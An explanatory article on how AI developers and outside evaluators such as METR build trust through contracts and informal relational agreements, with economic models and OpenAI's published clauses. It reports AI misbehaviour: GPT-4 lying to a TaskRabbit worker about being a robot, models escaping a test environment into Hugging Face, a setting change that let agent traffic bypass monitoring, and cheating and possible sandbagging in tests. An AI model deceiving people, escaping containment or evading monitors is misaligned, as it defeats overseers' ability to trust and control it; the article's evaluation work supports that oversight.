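# How AI developers and outside evaluators build and keep trust without enforceable contracts

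## Outside evaluation of AI models and what can be enforced

In an outside evaluation, an organisation that does not belong to an AI company tests the company's models or checks its safety claims. These companies develop "frontier" AI, and the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The practice of outside evaluation took its present shape in 2023 and has stayed mostly voluntary. The developer decides whether to let an evaluator in, and if it does, the two sign a private contract that sets the terms.

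The case for outside evaluation starts from a conflict of interest. A developer has to judge whether its model is safe enough to release, but it also wants to release the model early and hold its place in the market. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some of the relevant details are trade secrets, some would help an attacker, and most need an expert to interpret them. Brundage and colleagues favour the approach used in financial auditing, in which an independent expert sees the confidential material and tells outsiders what to conclude from it. The developer must then trust the evaluator with its secrets and the public must trust the evaluator to speak freely, but a contract that supports one kind of trust can easily damage the other.

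The evaluators are few and small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on the safety evaluation of frontier models. The best documented evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks and Irregular on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI runs benchmarks and tracks the pace of the field. Two government bodies do similar work, the UK's AI Security Institute (over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has far fewer resources. METR discloses more about its terms with developers than its peers do, so a good deal of what outsiders know about such arrangements is specific to METR.

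### What evaluators do and what they get to see

The most familiar kind of outside evaluation is testing a model before release. The developer gives the evaluator access to a late version of the model, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another), and the evaluator runs it on tasks prepared in advance. METR published summaries of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

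Reviewing a risk report is closer to refereeing a scientific paper. The developer argues in the report that its models pose little danger of, for example, sabotaging the company's own work, and the evaluator checks the argument against evidence the public does not have. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR examined the company's method, its test results, and its descriptions of how it deployed and safeguarded the models.

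In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate what the models had done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

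Evaluators also work inside companies when there has been no incident. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found, among other flaws, that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring. METR thought this flaw would have been hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The main argument for letting evaluators work inside a company is that they can find flaws like this.

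How much an evaluation reveals depends on the evaluator's access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, much as a customer would. Access to the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers, can expose a motive or a suspicion that the answer leaves out. A model without safeguards, or "helpful-only" model, lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, so evaluators can see what it is able to do when it doesn't refuse. White-box access goes deeper and lets the evaluator examine the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the activity inside the network.

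At the start of 2026, most evaluators had black-box access at best, and Brundage and colleagues found that access rarely began more than a few weeks before a launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further soon afterwards for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

### The pilots of 2023

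METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Before that, it had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the GPT-4 test. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down, all without human help.

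The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing a language model on a new server. In an episode that became famous, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. But ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

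The finding was seriously limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that ARC would need to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning to judge it reliably.

In 2024 METR said publicly that these exercises had been an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, correcting the many readers who thought it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and no one formally expected its findings to affect a decision to release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It wanted formal arrangements with committed access but had none at that point.

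A survey of company practice in the same year argued that developers were barely using outside evaluators. Many people in AI safety assumed that METR had standing access to unreleased models, but it appeared to have had no special access since the pilots. The survey also distinguished evaluation, which uses test suites that may have taken thousands of hours to build, from "red-teaming", in which a handful of specialists might each spend some ten hours trying to provoke bad behaviour. The survey slightly overstated the lack of outside evaluation, since Google had given outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn down its safety filters. Developers also had a practical reason to limit this work, as Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its staff.

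### Five promises

METR's correction in effect lists promises that nobody had made. An outside evaluation can involve five promises: access, time to use it, confidentiality, publication, and action on the findings. A court can enforce a promise if it is definite and the party making it has legally bound itself to keep it. The evaluator's promise of confidentiality is usually enforceable because it is in a signed contract. The developer's promises about future access and acting on the findings are usually not legally binding. If they exist at all, they are in a policy document or a chief executive's statement.

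General statements about contracts between developers and evaluators are tentative, because the parties negotiate them one at a time and keep most of them confidential, and few outsiders have read one. Written agreements do exist. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) has announced that it advised METR on negotiating agreements for the assessment of four developers.

The evaluator promises **confidentiality**. If it breaks a non-disclosure agreement, the developer can ask a court to stop the disclosure or award damages. A lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a serious threat to an organisation of fifty people, and evaluators organise their work to avoid one. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing,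 and they refer to it by a codename. The law can still force the disclosure of confidential information. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

Developers decide what **access** to promise outside evaluators, and their public promises are weak. Anthropic's safety policy provides for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's speaks of working with third parties "when available and feasible". A judge would have no standard for deciding whether a developer had broken either promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host evaluators on its premises, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. A unilateral commitment has no counterparty who could sue to enforce it. The same month, most of the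 large US technology companies backed a one-page White House accord that encourages them to work with an outside evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

A contract for a single engagement can be much more precise. It can list the models, documents and staff that the evaluator may consult, and a developer that withheld them would be in breach. Suing would still make little sense for most evaluators. An unpaid evaluator would struggle to show a financial loss, and it would be suing the only party that could give it access again. Brundage and colleagues think this dependence implicitly pressures evaluators to avoid findings that might stop a developer from inviting them back.

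Law has begun to create enforceable duties that the contracts lack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use independent external evaluators. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither gives any particular evaluator a right to be chosen. Government institutes work under their own agreements.

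The developer also decides how much **time** evaluators get. They seldom get more than a few weeks and often get only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. A contract can fix the dates, but it can't as easily guarantee that the time will be usable. Brundage and colleagues list ways that time is lost, including limits on how many requests the evaluator may send, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates to the model midway that invalidate earlier results. Extra time tends to be a favour from the developer. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but early drafts of their report left questions open, so OpenAI agreed to further visits and they spent six days there.

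On **publication**, the evaluator promises not to publish confidential information, and the developer may promise not to block publication of the rest. A developer with a right to approve the report can block all of it, while one with only a right to redact can remove only certain information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If nearly everything the evaluator saw is confidential, that term is close to a veto over the report. This is why the wording of OpenAI's contracts matters.

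An evaluator can enforce a right to publish only if it has that right in writing, and the terms vary by evaluator. Anthropic told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. About a week later, it gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This concession went to the evaluator with the longest record of working with the company, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than legal form in securing it.

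**Action on the findings** is the promise that matters most to outsiders, and it is the weakest of the five. METR's public report on the holes it found in Anthropic's monitoring described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers make a named senior employee answerable for the response, send serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and publish which recommendations they will adopt. In most cases, a developer that changed nothing after a damning report would break no contract. Anthropic did act quickly on some of the serious findings. A more likely explanation than contractual obligation is what economists call a relational contract, an informal agreement that lasts because both sides value the future of the relationship.

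## How an agreement can hold without a court

Businesses relied on relational contracts long before economists modelled them. The law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), to find out when manufacturers used contract law. Manufacturers often planned large deals in detail, but they seldom turned to the contract when something went wrong.

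Many firms had no contract to rely on for routine orders. Buyers and sellers sent each other forms with conflicting small print, and clerks filed both without reading the back. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that between 59.5% and 75% had produced no agreed terms or no binding contract, depending on the year. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected to be able to cancel an order by paying the seller's main expenses, although this was legally a breach. Seven people said their firms regularly used a kind of supply contract that Wisconsin courts would probably not enforce. Three of them were company lawyers who knew this, and none of the seven thought it mattered.

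These businesspeople kept their word mostly because they wanted the next order. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. One agent explained that if a delivery was late, you telephoned the other man and didn't cite contract clauses "if you ever want to do business again". Some buyers sent report cards on their suppliers to the suppliers' top management. Lawsuits tended to come when there was no future business to protect. A car dealer whose franchise the manufacturer had already cancelled, for example, had little to lose by suing.

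Macaulay warned that his sample might be badly biased. His explanation also depends partly on the goods. A buyer can usually test whether a machine part is what he ordered, but it is much harder to check whether an evaluation was thorough. William Evan objected in a published comment that the study gave too little weight to bargaining power, and one of Macaulay's own examples supports the objection. Car manufacturers carefully drafted agreements that gave their parts suppliers few, if any, legal rights against them. The agreements between AI developers and evaluators look more like these than like a deal between equals who trust each other.

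### The condition for keeping a promise

*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) explains why two parties might need an informal agreement even when courts work well. A formal contract has to describe in advance what each side must do, in terms a judge can check afterwards. An informal agreement can depend on things that only the two parties observe, or that would cost too much to write down. But because no judge can enforce it, it must be "self-enforcing", meaning that neither side ever gains by breaking it.

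A simplified version of their condition uses four quantities. A party can gain D, once, by breaking its promise. In each period, having the relationship is worth v more to that party than going without it. The party weights next period's benefits by δ, a number between 0 and 1, the following period's by δ², and so on. The chance that the other side notices the breach and ends the relationship is p.

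If the relationship ends, the party loses v in every later period. Seen from today, that loss is δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which adds up to v·δ/(1−δ). Since the loss comes only with probability p, the expected cost of the breach is p times that sum. A party that cares only about its own gain therefore keeps its word when

D ≤ p·v·δ/(1−δ)

The limit is the same for a party that would keep cheating until caught, because each further breach offers the same gain at the same risk.

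Suppose that v = 2 and δ = 0.9, so δ/(1−δ) is 9. If the other side is certain to notice a breach (p = 1), the party resists any temptation up to 18. If the chance of being noticed is one in four (p = 0.25), the limit falls to 4.5. A party that could gain 10 from a breach would therefore keep its word in the first case and break it in the second, even though it values the relationship equally in both.

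The result is even more sensitive to δ, as the limits for v = 2 show:

| δ | δ/(1−δ) | Largest D resisted if p = 1 | Largest D resisted if p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 38 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 198 | 49.5 |

Impatience and doubt about whether the relationship will last both lower δ. If a party sees a 20% chance each period that the other side will go bankrupt or be sold, its δ can't exceed 0.8, however patient it is. Frequent dealing helps by raising the limit. If two parties meet once a year and δ is 0.81, the limit for v = 2 and p = 1 is about 8.5. If they meet every six months and still gain 2 each time, δ per period is 0.9 and the limit is 18.

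A good reputation doesn't automatically produce v. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which a firm that sells shoddy goods to one customer loses all its customers in the next period. The paper shows that this threat doesn't keep firms honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products, because a firm that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers have to pay a premium above that cost, and the future premiums must be worth more to the firm than the one-off gain from cheating.

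Klein and Leffler found that such a premium exists under fairly ordinary conditions. At an interest rate of 5%, one exists as long as a cheating firm can't expand its output by more than about 20 times what it would sell honestly. The premium has to be larger if customers don't talk to each other, if they forget, or if new and ignorant customers keep arriving. Spending that a firm can't recover, such as advertising, also reassures customers because it shows that the firm expects to earn the premium for years.

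### The same pressure on both sides

None of these papers is about AI, so applying the condition to developers and evaluators is an inference, though a fairly direct one when a developer has promised an evaluator continued access. The developer's D is what it would gain by shutting the evaluator out, for instance by avoiding an awkward finding and saving its engineers' time. Its v is what the evaluator provides, such as finding flaws before an attacker does and giving some outside support to the developer's safety claims.

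An evaluator notices at once if its access stops, so the prospect of future dealings gives it real protection against that. It has much less protection against a developer that withholds a document the evaluator has never heard of. If the chance of discovering the omission is one in four, the evaluator has only a quarter of the protection it has against an open refusal. Developers will therefore probably be more reliable about the dates, logins and interviews they have promised than about the completeness of what they show.

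The condition works differently for an evaluator deciding how blunt to make its report. The developer may expect some tact in return for access, even if nobody has said so, and a harsh passage would breach that understanding. D is what speaking plainly is worth to the evaluator, both for its mission and for its standing with readers. The value of continued access is v, and p is the chance that the developer ends access in response. Suppose D = 4. With v = 2, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.25, the limit is 4.5, so the evaluator tones the passage down. If p were 0.1, the limit would be 1.8 and the evaluator would keep the passage.

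This can happen without anyone making a threat, and it is why Brundage and colleagues worry about evaluators who depend on a developer's invitation. It also means that a closer relationship is not always better. A higher v on the developer's side makes the developer less likely to cut the evaluator off, but a higher v on the evaluator's side makes the evaluator willing to soften more serious findings.

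Baker and colleagues show that, in their model, an agreement can hold as long as the relationship's total value to both sides exceeds their total temptation to cheat. This is because a fixed payment can move value from the side with more than enough to the side that might otherwise cheat. An unpaid evaluator and a developer can't do this directly, so each side's own stake in the relationship has to outweigh its own temptation. A developer with many other ways to reassure the public may have only a small stake.

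The condition does not account for the public's interests. A relational contract holds because of its value to the two parties, and they may be able to increase that value at someone else's expense. Among the manufacturers, Macaulay found that a seller's engineers would help a buyer's engineers solve a technical problem, and the buyer's engineers might return the favour by writing specifications that only that seller could meet. This kept the two teams on good terms but shut out other suppliers. A developer and an evaluator could likewise exchange generous access for gentle reports, and keep their word to each other for years. If the reports made readers trust a dangerous model, those readers would be worse off than with no evaluation at all. Paid auditors and credit rating agencies have faced the same temptation.

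It also matters what happens to the report when the two sides fall out. Baker and colleagues compared a supplier who owns the goods she makes with an employee whose employer owns them. If the employer breaks a promise to pay a bonus, the employee has no recourse, because the employer already has the goods. The independent supplier can withhold them until the buyer pays a negotiated price. But ownership also gives the supplier a reason to spend effort making the goods attractive to other buyers, even when that does nothing for this one.

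A right to publish gives the evaluator something like ownership of its report. If the developer breaks its promises, the evaluator can still publish, whereas a developer with the right to approve the report could also suppress it. As with ownership, there is a drawback, because an evaluator that controls its report might write it to impress donors or journalists. This seems less dangerous than a developer veto, but it gives developers a reason to care which evaluators receive the right.

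### Punishment by the partner and punishment by outsiders

In repeated dealing, the only penalty for a breach is the end of the relationship, which the injured party imposes by itself. Reputation adds a penalty from other people, who hear about the breach and treat the offender differently. Macaulay found both among the manufacturers he studied. An unhappy customer might not order again, and might also complain at a meeting of purchasing agents, so that the seller had to offer discounts to buyers it had never let down.

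One condition combines the two penalties. Let v₁ be what the relationship is worth in each period, and p₁ the chance that the partner notices the breach and leaves. Let v₂ be what the good opinion of outsiders is worth in each period, and p₂ the chance that they hear of the breach and withdraw that good opinion. A party keeps its word when D ≤ (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂)·δ/(1−δ). If v₁ = 2, p₁ = 1, v₂ = 6, p₂ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the limit on D is 45. If a non-disclosure agreement keeps outsiders from learning of the breach, p₂ falls to zero and the limit drops to 18.

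The 18 remains because an evaluator that has lost its access knows that it has, whatever it has signed, and can refuse to work with the developer again. But if its contract covers the terms and conduct of the engagement, it may be unable to tell the public what happened or warn other evaluators. A silent exit, in which a developer leaves an assessment and nobody tells the public, has the same effect. A published account can also be too vague to hurt the offender. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, they lose trust in the whole industry, and each firm bears only part of the loss its own cheating causes. Presumably the same would happen if an evaluator reported that an unnamed developer had withheld evidence.

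The best-known historical example of punishment by outsiders is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who entrusted goods to agents overseas. The economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1989 that they belonged to a coalition whose members all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any one of them. An agent who cheated stood to lose the whole group's business, so distant merchants could trust him without a court. News of misconduct travelled by letter. Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a review of Greif's later book, describes a Tunisian trader who complained from Sicily that his reputation was "being ruined" because an associate in Egypt had failed to pay two of his creditors, whose angry letters had gone all around the Mediterranean.

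Greif argued that even merchants who had lost nothing themselves had a reason to refuse to hire a known cheat, because he had little future business to lose and they would have to pay him more than an honest agent to keep him honest. But if changing agents is costly and merchants can't see how agents treat other people, an employer may keep a cheat who has served him well, and the threat of a collective boycott fails.

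Historians also disagree about whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of the cases cited as evidence shows one. They find that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that some of them had a looser network of trusted associates with no clear membership. Greif rejects each of these claims in his reply, *The Maghribi traders* (2012), and adds that he had always acknowledged the traders' use of courts for various purposes. In both accounts, though, people wrote to each other about who had behaved badly, and a non-disclosure agreement can forbid that.

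Partners can punish a breach more strongly, without publicizing it, if several of them act together. Levin, an economist who studied informal promises between firms and their workers, compared a single commitment to the whole workforce with separate commitments to individuals or groups. The single commitment can motivate people more, but it is harder to change. Evaluators might get a similar benefit if a developer promised all of them the same access and each treated a breach against one as a breach against all. They would have to be free to tell each other about breaches, and the developer would find it harder to make an exception for an evaluator it had good reason to distrust.

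### Whether written terms help or harm trust

Some of the businessmen Macaulay interviewed thought that formal contracts get in the way of informal agreements. They said that a detailed contract suggests distrust, and that the other side then does only what the document requires. They also wanted to keep their own obligations vague so that they could renegotiate when circumstances changed.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on hurt feelings. In their model, a firm offers a worker two bonuses. One depends on a measure that a court could check but that only imperfectly captures the worker's contribution. The other depends on the firm's own judgement of the real contribution, and the firm pays it only to protect its reputation. The firm has reason to want both, because measurable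 targets can backfire. Sears, for example, paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need.

A better court-enforceable measure can make an informal agreement harder to keep. A firm that refuses to pay the informal bonus loses the worker's trust, but it can still employ people under the formal contract. If that contract is nearly as good as the full arrangement, the firm loses little by breaking its promise. Suppose the full arrangement is worth 5 per period and the formal contract alone is worth 3. The difference, v, is 2, and with p = 1 and δ = 0.9 the firm resists temptations up to 18. If a better measure raises the value of the formal contract alone to 4.5 and leaves the full arrangement at 5, v falls to 0.5 and the firm resists temptations only up to 4.5. Baker and colleagues show that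 a good enough formal contract can make every informal agreement impossible, including some that would have produced the best possible result.

In their model, written terms can also strengthen trust. If the better measure raises the value of the full arrangement to 7 but the value of the formal contract alone only to 4, v becomes 3 and the limit rises to 27. Baker and colleagues found that in some cases neither a formal nor an informal contract is profitable alone, but a combination is. Whether written terms strengthen or weaken trust therefore depends on whether they add more value to the relationship or to what the parties have left if it breaks down.

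The main evidence that formal contracts and "relational governance" support each other comes from Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* Relational governance means trust and habits such as sharing information and solving problems together. Poppo and Zenger used survey data on companies' purchases of information services to compare how far each contract was tailored to the exchange with how much the two sides relied on relational governance. Managers with more customised contracts also reported more relational governance, the opposite of what we would expect if one replaced the other. Using both was associated with better performance. Poppo and Zenger argue that a contract makes expectations clear but can't cover everything, so the parties need trust to deal with the rest.

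This is evidence against the view that contracts generally poison trust, but it doesn't refute the model. A survey can more easily show that contracts and trust occur together than show which one produces the other, and people who expect to work together for a long time have reason to invest in both. Companies that buy computing services can also usually find another supplier and sue the one they have, but few evaluators are in that position. In an essay on their twenty years of joint work, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe a later project on how formal contracts between firms might help them adapt informally as events unfold.

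The theory suggests judging each term of an AI evaluation agreement by how it changes what each side would lose if the relationship ended. A clause that guaranteed an evaluator access for another year, whatever it published, would make a harsh report less likely to end the relationship. In the earlier example, cutting p from 0.25 to 0.1 was enough to keep the harsh passage in. Mandatory audits like those in Illinois's SB 315 would give evaluators other work, making them less dependent on any one developer. This would benefit the public, because an evaluator with less to lose is freer to be blunt, although Baker and colleagues would count a better fallback as a weakness in a relational contract. Mandatory audits would do less to restrain developers, because a developer that can replace a critical evaluator with a more accommodating one loses little by ending the relationship, even if the law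 says it must hire somebody.

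## OpenAI's contracts with its outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), a blog post about how the company works with outside evaluators, includes an appendix with three passages from its agreements with them. The passages give outsiders a rare look at which promises a court could enforce. OpenAI calls them illustrative and leaves some text out. They seem to come from more than one document, because two call the evaluator a "Supplier" and the third uses "Researcher" or "Receiving Party", so there may be no single evaluator who signed all three.

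### What the clauses require

The definition of confidential information covers anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator learns during the work. It also covers whatever the evaluator produces, which would include test results and draft reports. It excludes information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it lawfully gets from somebody else. The evaluator must keep everything else secret, take reasonable steps to protect it, and use it only for its work for OpenAI, while OpenAI has none of these duties.

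The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator can't compare them with another evaluator's or show the public a clause that OpenAI has broken. OpenAI has made the reprinted passages public itself, so evaluators are presumably free to discuss those, but not the rest.

The contract's publication terms let the evaluator use its work for research, academic or educational purposes under three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement, and the evaluator must submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it. OpenAI promises only that the evaluator may use its own work, and it can block publication by withholding approval, even if the report contains nothing confidential. The terms set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing.

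The same clause makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date the evaluator proposes to publish, so releasing the model lifts this restriction. But the definition treats versions and snapshots of a model separately, so results from an early version, or from one without safeguards, may stay confidential after the launch. The restriction remains in place if OpenAI never releases the model. On this wording, an evaluator that persuaded OpenAI a model was too dangerous to release would have to keep its results confidential for longer than one that found nothing wrong.

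The third passage contains the clearest limits on OpenAI's side. Confidentiality ends two years after the evaluator receives the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information such as a training method that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than a year later, so a warning delayed by two years would probably concern a model that most users had already stopped using.

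The third passage also lets a researcher publish non-commercial findings from the publicly available version of a model, apparently without OpenAI's approval. An evaluator who signed only this version would be much freer to publish after a launch than one bound by the publication clause. The two-year limit and this exception both bind OpenAI by stopping it from enforcing secrecy. The evaluator may also disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A regulator with legal powers could therefore obtain the evidence, but the passage has no exception for an evaluator who wants to tell a regulator voluntarily.

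None of the three passages guarantees the evaluator another engagement, a minimum number of days, a particular version of the model, or complete answers to its questions. None requires OpenAI to act on a finding or protects an evaluator from losing access after a critical report. The full contracts may contain some of these terms, and an agreement for a specific piece of work would normally describe that work. OpenAI says in the blog post that it gives deeper access where safety questions require it and that payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator would find it hard to sue over these statements of principle.

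### GPT-5 and the informal understanding about review

Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. The testers, who included METR, SecureBio and Irregular, received early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own test results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity also tested versions with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read the raw chain of thought. Separately, a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and rated how much it would help a novice.

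METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, said that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of past models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about anything that could make the test results misleading, and the answers increased METR's confidence.

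METR published a summary of the answers OpenAI gave three months later about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of nothing that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Its conclusion that the model posed little risk therefore depended partly on OpenAI's honesty about things METR couldn't see. The prospect of future dealings does least to prevent breaches that are hard to detect, such as a false answer about these things.

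OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before METR published it. When a reader asked what had been removed, METR's Lucas Sato listed further details and wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. His claim is believable, but readers would need the details of the checklist to judge how far to trust OpenAI's assurances.

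In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, but that it had "an informal understanding" that the teams would check for confidential information, not approve its conclusions about safety. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to their review. It acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

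An enforceable agreement let OpenAI suppress the report, and an unenforceable one committed it not to use this power to change the conclusions. Economists call the second kind a relational contract. The two sides may have understood it differently. In a blog post from the same month, OpenAI gave factual accuracy as a second purpose of its review, and a company that disputes an evaluator's facts can end up disputing its conclusions.

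The understanding seems to have held. When METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it included nearly the same note about OpenAI's approval. By then OpenAI was also telling METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company, so access had grown while the formal terms had barely changed. OpenAI approved the report even though METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR added that, without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, it couldn't check whether future models were merely getting better at evading the company's monitoring.

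This record is weaker evidence than it appears, because outsiders see only the reports that OpenAI approved. If OpenAI had blocked a report, the evaluator's contract might have kept the evaluator from saying so. METR's assurances about tone and conclusions also cover only its own reports, and OpenAI's other testers have disclosed less about how their reviews went.

### Advice on an open model

In another kind of evaluation, OpenAI ran the tests itself and invited outside evaluators to criticise its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone could download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI tried to do this itself because few outsiders had the equipment or expertise.

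OpenAI drew the limits tightly. As METR (2025) describes them, recommendations had to concern better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR was not asked whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It read a draft paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on an earlier model, met OpenAI's researchers, and made 17 recommendations, of which it classed six as highly urgent. METR's own count of what OpenAI adopted is as follows:

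| Subject of the recommendation | Highly urgent: adopted / made | All: adopted / made |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
| Safeguards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Total | 5 / 6 | 8 / 17 |

OpenAI counted nine, probably because it included one that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI took most of the urgent advice but only three of the other 11 recommendations. Some of the changes were substantial. METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that mattered because it was the only one of four on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten experts. An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining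 the recommendations it did not take, and listed them in an appendix to the gpt-oss model card, the document describing the model and its tests. The published contract passages did not require OpenAI to adopt any recommendations or to explain why it declined them.

OpenAI didn't fully adopt one urgent recommendation, which was to state clearly what results would make it classify a model as having "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy treats a model as seriously dangerous. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

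OpenAI requested only one material edit, which concerned this same recommendation. METR had discussed differences between the published paper and an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed up. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because OpenAI considers the contents of drafts confidential. METR complied, told readers what kind of passage it had removed, and said its conclusions had not changed. The contract allowed the request, and confidentiality may have been OpenAI's only motive. But the edit removed evidence about the point on which OpenAI had been least forthcoming, which shows that a confidentiality rule can affect an assessment even when its conclusions stay the same.

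### The dispute over testing time

The published passages set no minimum testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and quoted a current tester who called the change reckless. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* noted that the shorter timetable applied to OpenAI's own safety staff as well as to outside groups.

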